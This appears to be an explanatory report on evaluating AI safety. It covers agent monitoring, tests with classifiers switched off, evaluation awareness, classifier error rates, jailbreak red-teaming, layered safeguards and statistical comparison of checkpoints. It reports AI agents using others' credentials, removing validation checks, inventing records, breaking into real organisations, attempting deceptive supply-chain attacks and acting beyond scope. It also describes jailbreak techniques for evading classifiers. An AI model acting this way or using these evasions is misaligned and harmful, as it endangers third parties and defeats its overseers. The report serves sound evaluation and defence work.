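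OpenAI ran a simulation of this sort for GPT-6 Astra, using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The monitor raised roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour by Astra as by GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratio is more trustworthy than either count because the same monitor judged both models. But if Astra's misbehaviour were harder for the monitor to detect than Sol's, the ratio would make Astra look better than it was. This is a real possibility, because OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts.

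**Auditing by AI agents** searches for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to alter tasks and environments, see how the model reacts, and try again with changes more likely to cause a failure. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. An audit can prove that a failure is possible, but the share of audits that find one doesn't show how often it happens in normal use, because the auditor keeps changing the situation until something goes wrong. To estimate that frequency, OpenAI turns the confirmed findings into new fixed tests.

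Anthropic's September card draws similar evidence from a fixed test, which contains a hidden side task, and from observation of real work, through a review of internal use. In July, Anthropic also reviewed the logs of 141,006 past runs of its hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The incident rate should be calculated only over the runs in which a faulty test environment let the model reach the internet, because a model could not have broken into a real organisation in the others.

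### The UK institute's tests with classifiers off

As a trusted testing partner, AISI can have developers' classifiers switched off, and in 2026 it published two sets of results on what agents did without being asked. The first set was unplanned and came from a July comparison of two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. The classifiers were off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived people to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

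Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 Sol runs (3%). The incident shows that the behaviour is possible, but these percentages are a weak measure of how often it happens because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort. A mistake in some of the task prompts also led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although a few misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

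The incident also shows that testing a model with its classifiers switched off is dangerous, because the test itself loses their protection and needs other safeguards. AISI's staff discovered the activity through general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the runs as they happened. After studying the incident further, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI ran Zero Energy with internet access turned off.

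*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's second study, which was designed so that the models could reach nothing real. It used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, including any websites and people the agent tries to contact. AISI gave the models a hacking evaluation to complete and watched for attacks on targets outside it. The classifiers were off again because they are meant to block such attacks, and AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt without them.

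GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which harms people by tampering with software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 completed none, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI used a smaller set of tests for it. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so unclear rules can't explain all of the behaviour.

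In many runs, Astra first asked whether it was allowed to attack and received an automatic reply that left the decision to it. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even in runs where it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Astra would score best of the three on a measure that rewarded asking, but it scores worst on AISI's measure, which is whether the model completes the attack.

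OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within an authorised target had the opposite result. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, as the software security company Socket reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. This suggests that Astra fixed the problem, while the other test suggests that Astra made it more than four times as common.

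Both results may be right, because a model's propensity depends on the situation and the two organisations created different ones. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI had good reason to train Astra to stay within its target, and fixed tests are best at showing progress on failures a developer already knows about. AISI also built its scenarios from past incidents, but its simulation responded to what the agent did, which probably gave Astra more ways to go wrong. If so, Astra learned to respect the kinds of boundaries OpenAI tested, but that behaviour generalised only partly to other kinds. The 54,000 replayed tasks are better evidence about ordinary coding work, while AISI's 29.2% is more relevant to what an agent without outside safeguards might do during a hacking evaluation. A developer about to run such an evaluation should plan for a similar rate.

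### When the model recognises the test

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September results. The model may have behaved differently because it detected signs that its surroundings were artificial. This is a form of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is probably the biggest threat to these measurements, because it can bias all of them and a larger sample would not reduce the bias.

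Tests may exaggerate a model's misbehaviour as well as hide it. The usual worry is that they hide it, because a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Transformer, a publication about AI, raised this worry when GPT-6 Astra was released, suggesting that the model might be pretending to behave well in order to pass. OpenAI has found the reverse in at least one setting. It studied models that do a lot of *metagaming*, its term for reasoning about how they will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and found that they respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI was somewhat surprised by this, and its experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model takes the test to be about. For instance, a model might ignore a warning that it reads as an artificial obstacle in a test of persistence, but stop at the same warning in real work.

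In the same study, the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production. To see why a biased test can still rank models correctly, suppose that each model's violation rate in a test is its rate in real use, r, plus an error e caused by its reaction to the test. The difference between two models' test scores is then

(r₂ − r₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

If both models react to tests in the same way, the errors in their scores cancel and the comparison is sound, even though neither score is correct. If the newer model is better at spotting tests, the errors may not cancel, and some or all of an apparent improvement could come from the difference in errors. This is a good reason to worry about a rising trend in evaluation awareness. OpenAI saw more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so the errors may well differ even between closely related models.

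A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test, with worse consequences than a misleading score. In the incidents that Anthropic found in its logs, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, so it was reasonable at first to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The models responded differently once the evidence suggested that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real production systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, but then reasoned that everything was simulated after all. Only a newer research prototype concluded that the target was real and stopped, and even that model went further than Anthropic would have liked. If a model behaves worse whenever it thinks nothing is real, its test scores may overstate the danger in ordinary use, but they do indicate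 how it would behave if it mistook real systems for simulated ones.

Evaluation awareness is difficult to measure. The most direct method is to search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. OpenAI revised its Astra card in September to clarify that it counts only metagaming that the model puts into words. The card separately counts *oversight gaming*, in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Both counts miss awareness that never appears in the text, and Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than Sol had. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a model mistook the test for real work.

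Realism checks look for details that reveal that a scenario is a test. A tester can mix test transcripts with real ones, see how well a model tells them apart, then fix the details it relied on and try again. Replayed production conversations are more realistic because real users wrote them, but OpenAI acknowledges that a simulated tool response can still reveal the test if it contradicts an earlier one. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in one of its own sandboxes. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

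OpenAI also checks whether test results keep predicting what models do in live use. This seems the most informative check, because it directly measures the error in those predictions. It has to be repeated for each new model, since a new model may recognise a test environment that fooled the previous one. It also works only for behaviour that is common and mild enough to observe in production, so testers cannot use it to compare simulated supply-chain attacks with a sample of real ones. For the most serious failures, testers also have to trade realism against safety. AISI ran its July test on the open internet, which made the test realistic but put strangers at risk. The simulation it used in September protected them but gave Astra more reason to suspect that the environment was fake.

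## Measuring the full system and what each layer adds

Switching the classifiers back on should reduce the number of harmful answers that reach a user. A tester can measure the reduction by attacking the finished product, but a single score doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the layers around it. To find out, the tester also has to measure the layers separately, starting with the classifier.

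### Scoring a classifier

How much a classifier blocks depends on the cut-off that the developer has chosen for its scores. Two error rates describe how well it works:

miss rate = harmful exchanges that the classifier lets through ÷ all harmful exchanges

false-positive rate = harmless exchanges that the classifier blocks ÷ all harmless exchanges

Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but blocks more harmless exchanges, so a developer can improve either number by letting the other get worse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from Anthropic that held up well against thousands of hours of attacks but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

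False positives matter so much because real attempts are rare. Suppose that 10 in every million conversations are serious attempts to get weapons advice. A classifier with a 5% miss rate would catch nine or ten of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would also block about 500 harmless conversations, so about 98% of its flags would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student may be refused much more often than the average suggests.

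A sensible way to choose a cut-off is to fix the acceptable false-positive rate first. For a later version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cut-offs for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits. For example, the guarded system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of the multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, than the unguarded system did. Testers can also compare two classifiers fairly by measuring their miss rates at the same false-positive rate. They should test each classifier on some jailbreaks that weren't used to choose its cut-off, because it will look slightly too good on the ones that were.

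Measuring a miss rate also requires defining what counts as a catch. Anthropic's output classifier can stop an answer partway through, but the user may already have read something useful by then. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point, and notes that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

A classifier also uses computing power and can delay the answer. In the Frontier Model Forum's rough ranking, prompting a general language model to judge every exchange is usually the most expensive option, a model trained for the job is often cheaper, and a probe that reads the main model's activations is cheapest. A smaller classifier saves money but may miss more, so miss and false-positive rates are hard to judge without knowing what the classifier costs to run.

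### Testing the assembled system

Good classifier scores don't guarantee a safe product, since the connections between the parts can fail too. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends five steps for testing protections against misuse. A developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have to stop, and what the developer is assuming.
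2. List the safeguards it plans to use. *System safeguards* stop someone who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, *access safeguards* keep attackers from reaching it at all, and *maintenance safeguards* keep the other protections effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, by attacking the whole system or its components and by running fixed or automated tests. Third parties should collect some of this evidence or check it.
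4. Plan to repeat the assessment regularly, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim in step 1, preferably with outsiders reviewing the reasoning.

AISI's "safeguards" can include trained refusals as well as external protections, so its five steps don't by themselves separate the model's contribution from that of the external protections. The steps also don't cover security against theft of the weights.

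The most informative evidence in step 3 usually comes from an adaptive *red team*, a group of people who attack the system and adjust their approach based on its replies. They can find attacks that a fixed set of jailbreaks would miss. Red teams mainly look for a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that gets answers to most harmful questions in a subject. A single leaked answer is less serious, because making a weapon takes many steps.

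Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a process in N steps. In a simplified version, an attacker needs a detailed answer at every step and has a 60% chance of getting each one. With ten independent steps, the chance of success is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation probably overstates how well the safeguards work, because a disguise that works on one question may well work on the next, and an attacker can try again after a failure.

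Since a patient attacker may eventually find a universal jailbreak, testers often measure how long an expert takes to find one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

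The improvement was also very uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, and the same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology, so an average across products or subjects is a poor guide to any particular one. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and AISI thinks the effort that developers put into their defences matters more than capability.

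The number of expert hours an attack takes depends on the expert, the tools and the information available. Sharma and colleagues told their red team how the system was built and which submitted answers had passed the grading threshold. This probably made the attack easier than it would be for an outsider. Better tools can also make an old estimate out of date, because seven hours of expert work is a much weaker barrier if a program can do most of it. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

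*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording a curve for each attacker instead of a single length of time. The curve shows how many harmful requests the attacker has had fulfilled after each hour of work, with each answer graded from 0 for no help to 1 for as much help as the helpful-only model would give. This captures partial failures, such as when an attacker gets three useful answers on the first day and then nothing for a week.

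Some protections would disrupt this test if they were switched on. Constant account bans, for example, would leave the red team less time to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling the red team when they would have lost their account and adding a time penalty. The developer sets the penalty using a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. This is a practical way to combine layers, but someone still has to check that the bans work in the real product.

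AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how to use these hours to make a decision. The developer estimates how much time the model would save an attacker, how long evading the safeguards would take, and how much time attackers are willing to spend. Most attackers gain little from the model if evading the safeguards takes longer than the model saves. The estimates of how long attackers will persist come partly from expert judgement, so the final risk figure is much less certain than the hours used to calculate it.

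The time needed to detect and repair a failure also matters. Suppose attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 60 days, and the developer takes nine days to notice it and one day to fix it. The product is open to attack for 10 days in every 60, or 17% of the time. Halving the repair time would reduce this only to 16%, while halving the detection time would reduce it to 9%. Clymer and colleagues therefore include continued red-teaming and payments for reported jailbreaks in their example. They also allow the developer one month to respond, a figure they call arbitrary, and require the forecast risk to stay below the limit for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stop working.

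### One model with and without classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are a useful test case because Sharma and colleagues measured the same model with different layers around it. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A helpful-only model used it to generate harmful and harmless requests and answers. The researchers then translated and paraphrased these examples, disguised some as jailbreaks, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results.

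To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak that would make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained all ten answers with even half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. In some of the most successful reports, participants exploited the grading by extracting long answers, which earned points through volume.

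One report did seem to succeed at first, because of a fault in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the product. After the classifier flagged an answer, the user could still receive up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text). A test of the classifier alone would have counted the answer as caught. The Frontier Model Forum gives this kind of failure as its reason for testing protections together as well as separately, since parts that work correctly alone can still fail in combination.

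To find out what each layer added, the researchers took a random 10% of the red team's prompts and ran them through four configurations.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Share of the previous row's successes that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% | – |
| Model with refusal training | About 14% | About 88% |
| The same model with an input classifier | 2% | About 14% |
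| The same model with both classifiers | 0.5% | About 25% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded figures. It suggests that the classifiers provided most of the protection and that refusal training added very little. But the red team had written the prompts to get past the full system, including the refusals, so plain requests that the model would have refused were probably underrepresented. The success rate with the helpful-only model was low because the red team, in trying to avoid the safeguards, had often changed a question so much that answering it was no longer harmful.

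A layer's apparent contribution also depends on the order in which testers add the layers. The output classifier seems to contribute only 1.5 percentage points because the input classifier had already stopped the easier attacks. If the researchers had added the output classifier first, its measured contribution would probably have been larger.

Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers that needed less computation to run and had a narrower set of rules, covering only chemical weapons. They tested them automatically on jailbreaks held back from training. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model with refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The researchers had already discarded prompts that failed on a helpful-only model, which helps to explain why the success rate without classifiers was so much higher than the 14% in the table.

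The classifiers had modest drawbacks. They increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and needed 23.7% more computing power. However, these figures are for the later version, which the researchers tested with automated attacks. Human red-teamers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The study provides strong evidence that classifiers help, but it doesn't show that a single system had both the prototype's robustness to human red-teaming and the later version's 0.38-point increase in refusals.

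### The 2026 successor

Further attacks exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless when read without the question. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request.

They also measured how much such disguises degrade the model's answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. An attack can therefore get past a classifier and still produce much worse advice than the unguarded model would give. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that degrades the answers less.

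The exchange classifier was about 50% more expensive than the old pair, so the researchers put a cheap classifier in front of it. If the cheap one costs c₁ per exchange and passes a share e to an expensive one that costs c₂, the average cost is

c₁ + e · c₂

Their first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there only sends the traffic to the second classifier.

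The final version replaced the low-compute classifier with a probe. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier and combined the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to block.

| System | Model it protected | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
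| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious failure here means an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The fall in cost is large and convincing. The size of the fall in refusals depends on the comparison. The 0.05% refusal rate is far below the 0.38% reported in 2025, but only about a third below that of the rebuilt version of the same design, and slightly above those of the two intermediate systems.

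The improvement in robustness is less certain. The production version had one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, but if it were no better than the rebuilt 2025 design, a result that good would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage version either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools, so one group's failure to find a jailbreak in a limited time doesn't show that none exists.

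### How the layers multiply

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model produces it and the safeguards fail to stop it. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(harm gets through) = P(model complies) × P(safeguards miss, given that it complies)

The second factor is the *conditional miss rate*, the share of the model's harmful outputs that the external safeguards fail to stop. The formula doesn't assume that the model and the safeguards fail independently. It only requires the tester to measure both factors on the same attacks. (If an input classifier would have blocked a request, the tester still has to run it on the model alone to find out whether the model would have complied.)

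Suppose a checkpoint complies with 20% of attacks, and the safeguards miss 5% of the resulting harmful answers. The system's violation rate is 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%. A later checkpoint complies with 40% of attacks, but the developer has also improved the classifier, so the safeguards now miss only 2.5% of the harmful answers. The system's rate is still 0.40 × 0.025 = 1%. Someone who measured only this rate would not see that the model had become twice as likely to comply.

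A developer can also underestimate the system's failure rate by using the classifier's miss rate on all attacks instead of its conditional miss rate, which counts only attacks the model complies with. Suppose the model complies with 200 of 1,000 attacks, and the classifier misses 40 of those 200 and 10 of the other 800. The 10 misses do no harm because the model refuses those attacks. The conditional miss rate is 20%, and the system fails on 40 of the 1,000 attacks, or 4%. Multiplying the model's 20% compliance rate by the classifier's overall miss rate of 5% would give only 1%.

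The two kinds of failure are likely to occur together. A disguise that hides the purpose of a request from the model may also hide it from the classifier, especially if the developer built both from similar language models. Attackers also look for prompts that defeat both and discard the rest. The safest way to estimate the conditional miss rate is therefore to collect harmful answers from the model with the safeguards off, then measure what share of those exchanges the safeguards would have missed.

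Developers can choose layers that are less likely to fail together. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers scored about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. The scores from a probe and an external classifier were less closely correlated than those from two external classifiers. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external ones. The researchers chose the weights in each combination using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe combination. A second layer that is mediocre alone may therefore be more useful than a better one that makes the same mistakes as the first.

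### Crossing old and new

If a developer changes the model and the safeguards at the same time, comparing the old product with the new one can't show which change mattered. The solution is to test each model with each set of safeguards, which gives four combinations. In the masking example, if the miss rates are the same for both models, the results are:

| | Old safeguards (5% missed) | New safeguards (2.5% missed) |
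|---|---|---|
| Old model (20% compliance) | 1% | 0.5% |
| New model (40% compliance) | 2% | 1% |

The two released products are in opposite corners, and both score 1%. The new model doubles the violation rate with either set of safeguards, and the new safeguards halve it with either model. The product score didn't change because better filters offset a safety regression in the model.

The effects of the new model and the new safeguards multiply. Starting from the old product's rate of 1%, the new model alone doubles the rate to 2% and the new safeguards alone halve it to 0.5%, so together they leave it at 1%. Adding the changes in percentage points (+1 and −0.5) would wrongly suggest a final rate of 1.5%. When the effects don't seem to add up, the developer should compare ratios before looking for a more complicated explanation.

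Sometimes the ratios don't match either. If the new model with the new safeguards scored 2% instead of 1%, and the other three results stayed the same, the new safeguards would halve the old model's violation rate but leave the new model's rate unchanged. AISI suggests this could happen because a more capable model may converse with the attacker in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The classifier's conditional miss rate would then rise even though the classifier itself hadn't changed.

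In that case the developer should publish all four results and say that the effect of the safeguards depends on the model. If someone insists on a single figure for each change, the developer can average that change's effect over the two possible orders of making the changes. The model would then account for an increase of 1.25 points and the safeguards for a decrease of 0.25, for a total increase of 1 point. This convention is reasonable, but saying that the safeguards prevented a quarter of a point of harm in the new product would be misleading, because they made no difference there.

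The published comparisons of Constitutional Classifiers don't include all four combinations of model and classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared the 2025 design on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the exchange classifier on Claude Opus 4. They argue that the difference in models shouldn't substantially affect the comparison, because earlier work found that the system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The layer-by-layer results give this some support, but they compare a model with and without refusal training, not two models with different abilities. Testing Opus 4 with the 2025 classifiers would have answered the question more directly.

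Some combinations cannot be tested exactly, because a probe may need refitting for each checkpoint. The best substitute is to refit the probe with the same training data, method and false-positive limit, and to report that the probe changed.

Running a fixed set of prompts through all four combinations takes little effort and helps to locate the source of a change. But prompts developed against the old product give the new one the same unfair advantage that Astra had on OpenAI's jailbreak set, so the developer should also have people develop new attacks against all four.

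### What blocking hides

Logs from a live product can't easily replace these tests. When an input classifier blocks a request, the model never answers it, so nobody learns whether it would have complied. A compliance rate calculated from the remaining conversations covers only requests the classifier let through. A stricter classifier could make the model look safer just by removing the hardest requests from the sample.

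OpenAI has the same problem when a safeguard blocks one of its agents. A developer can recover some of the missing information by replaying blocked requests on the model alone, in a closed environment where nobody receives the answers.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided a similar problem when measuring refusals. They ran their production classifiers on live traffic for a month as a *shadow deployment*, in which a new system normally scores traffic without controlling what users see. The developer can see what a classifier would block before switching it on, but can't measure the miss rate this way, because nobody has labelled all the harmful conversations that the classifier passed.

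### Whether the system score is enough

A developer could reasonably want to judge only the full system. That is what users interact with, so its violation rate determines how much dangerous help they receive. Filters are also practical, because a developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model. A rule that penalised any weakening of the model's own refusals might also lead the developer to make the model refuse harmless requests.

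This is a good argument for using the system score to decide whether to release a particular product. It is a much weaker argument for ignoring the model's own safety, because the layers can fail together and the public product's filters may be off or missing in other settings. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging the safeguards separately for each major configuration.

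In the masking example, the public product stays at 1% while a version without external safeguards goes from 20% to 40%. The change in the model affects every product built on those weights, but the improved classifier helps only where the developer uses it. During training, the system around the model is sandboxes and monitoring, usually without the public product's classifiers, so a better chat filter can't make up for a checkpoint that has become more likely to act without permission.

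## Comparing one checkpoint with the next

To catch such a change, a developer has to test checkpoints during training and compare the results. The developer needs a schedule for these tests and a way to tell a real decline from random variation or a change in the test.

### Choosing when to test

The simplest schedule is to test at fixed time intervals, for example every two weeks. This catches changes that use little computing power, such as giving the model new tools. But two weeks may cover a large part of one training stage and almost none of another.

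Early policies tied tests to computing power instead. OpenAI's 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, called for tests at every doubling of *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods that get more out of the same hardware. Doublings space the tests unevenly. In a 100-day run that uses compute at a steady rate, the last four doublings end on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100, so there is no test between day 50 and the end. Doublings can also leave out post-training. If reinforcement learning adds 40% to the compute used in pretraining, the total never doubles, so a schedule based only on doublings would require no tests during the stage when a model may learn to cheat on its tasks.

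The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice among leading developers, gives no standard interval between tests and instead ties timing to the kind of risk and the size of the expected jump in ability. People with few resources usually can't use a model to do serious damage until it is widely available, so tests for that kind of misuse can wait until shortly before release. Tests for autonomous action and deception may need to come sooner, because a model could act without permission or undermine the tests before release. Tests may also need to come sooner for abilities that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated attacker stole the weights during training.

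Some developers look for jumps with *leading indicators*, which are cheap measurements that they repeat throughout a run. One is *perplexity*, a measure of how well the model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. If perplexity on virology papers suddenly fell, the developer could run its biology tests earlier. The Forum notes that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will affect real-world ability, so these indicators are better for triggering a full test than for replacing one. An unexpectedly low score may also need investigating, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

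These indicators mostly track capability. For behaviour, the closest thing to continuous testing is OpenAI's tracking of misalignment flags from one step of reinforcement learning to the next. The model is already doing the tasks, so collecting the data takes little extra effort. But as with staff use, the count can rise just because the tasks get harder. A developer can check for this by repeating a fixed set of tasks throughout the run and never training on them.

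It makes sense to combine these schedules. A developer could test at regular intervals, at the start and end of each training stage, whenever it changes the tasks or the grader, and after any jump in a leading indicator.

### Half-trained models and slow tests

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining continues text instead of answering requests. If a tester asks it for a program to break into a hospital database, it might write three more requests in the same style. A grader that counted this as a refusal would rate the checkpoint as very safe. The Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmark results for early models may also mean little before fine-tuning.

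One solution is to copy the checkpoint, give the copy a short round of post-training, test it and delete it, while the main run continues. Each copy should get the same examples for the same number of steps. For a capability test, the examples should teach the model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse. This works much less well for testing refusals, because the score may mostly reflect the added training.

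Post-training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so two copies of the same checkpoint can behave differently after it. The developer can repeat the short training several times on one checkpoint to see how much the scores vary. If the difference between two checkpoints is no larger than this variation, it is weak evidence of a change.

The Forum recommends comparing models at similar stages of development. A checkpoint halfway through pretraining is best compared with the previous model's halfway checkpoint, if the developer kept it. Comparing it with the finished previous model would mostly show the effect of the remaining training.

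Slow tests cause a different problem. The Forum says that largely automated comparisons take days, while a closer assessment of specific dangerous skills can take from a few days to a couple of weeks. If a developer starts a ten-day test every seven days, a defect that appears just after one checkpoint could go unnoticed for 17 days:

longest delay = interval between tests + time each test takes

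Testing every day would reduce the delay only to 11 days, while testing weekly with a two-day test would reduce it to nine. A developer might therefore run a quick automated test on every checkpoint and keep the slow tests for the end of each stage. The quick test could be a small part of a larger benchmark. The Forum describes developers who start with a small part and run the full benchmark if the first results come close to a level of concern.

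### Keeping the test the same

The difference between two scores is only informative about the checkpoints if nothing else has changed. The developer should therefore keep these things the same:

- the prompts or tasks, including any files and simulated environment
- the standing instructions and tools
- the sampling settings, the amount of thinking and the number of attempts
- the grader, including its version and its instructions
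- the external safeguards, which should be on for both checkpoints or off for both
- the skill, working hours and information of any human attackers
- the short post-training, if the checkpoints need it

A small change in the grader can have a large effect on the reported violation rate. If the true rate is 1% and the share of acceptable answers that the grader passes falls from 99.5% to 98.5%, the reported rate will rise by about one percentage point. OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-5.2 that the Instant version did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a set of known jailbreaks, and it traced some of the errors to the grader.

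OpenAI had also removed the prompts that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, handled safely. This makes a test more sensitive by focusing it on prompts where models differ. But if a later model started failing on the easy prompts, a test without them wouldn't detect it. A developer using a filtered set should also keep a random sample of the easy prompts.

Keeping the amount of thinking the same across models is harder than it used to be. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so two models at the same effort setting may do different amounts of thinking. In its June 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported capability as a curve across levels of effort instead of a single score. Developers could report safety results the same way, which would show whether a newer model is less safe at every level of effort or only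 when it thinks for longer.

Even the baseline can change. According to the same card, the scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. This is reasonable for comparing current products, but a developer tracking regressions needs to keep the old model's exact weights.

Sometimes a test has to change because the models have outgrown it or it contains mistakes. The developer can then run both versions on a checkpoint it has kept, and compare later checkpoints with that checkpoint's score on the new version. Comparing scores from different versions directly can produce a large error. For example, when Anthropic restated Fable 5's score, the model's violation rate on claude.ai appeared about three times lower than in June.

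It is better to run both the old and new versions of the test on at least two checkpoints, since the change may not affect them equally. If the new test raises one checkpoint's violation rate by 0.5 points and another's by 2, no single correction will convert old scores into new ones. When only the grader has changed, the developer can save money by regrading the old transcripts.

### Telling a decline from chance

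Imagine that one checkpoint commits 12 violations in 1,000 runs and the next commits 21. The rate has risen by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.2% to 2.1%. To see whether chance could explain this, divide the difference by its standard error, which is roughly the size of the differences that chance alone produces:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, and p is the rate across all 2,000 runs, or 1.65%. The standard error is 0.57 points, so z is about 1.6. Researchers usually look for a z at least 1.96 above or below zero, which would occur 5% of the time if the true rate had not changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.2 to +2.0 points, so the later checkpoint might be slightly better or much worse.

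The test was too small to answer the question. If the true rates were 1.2% and 2.1%, a comparison with 1,000 runs per checkpoint would detect the difference only about 35% of the time. This percentage is the test's *power*, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The number of runs needed for each checkpoint is then approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

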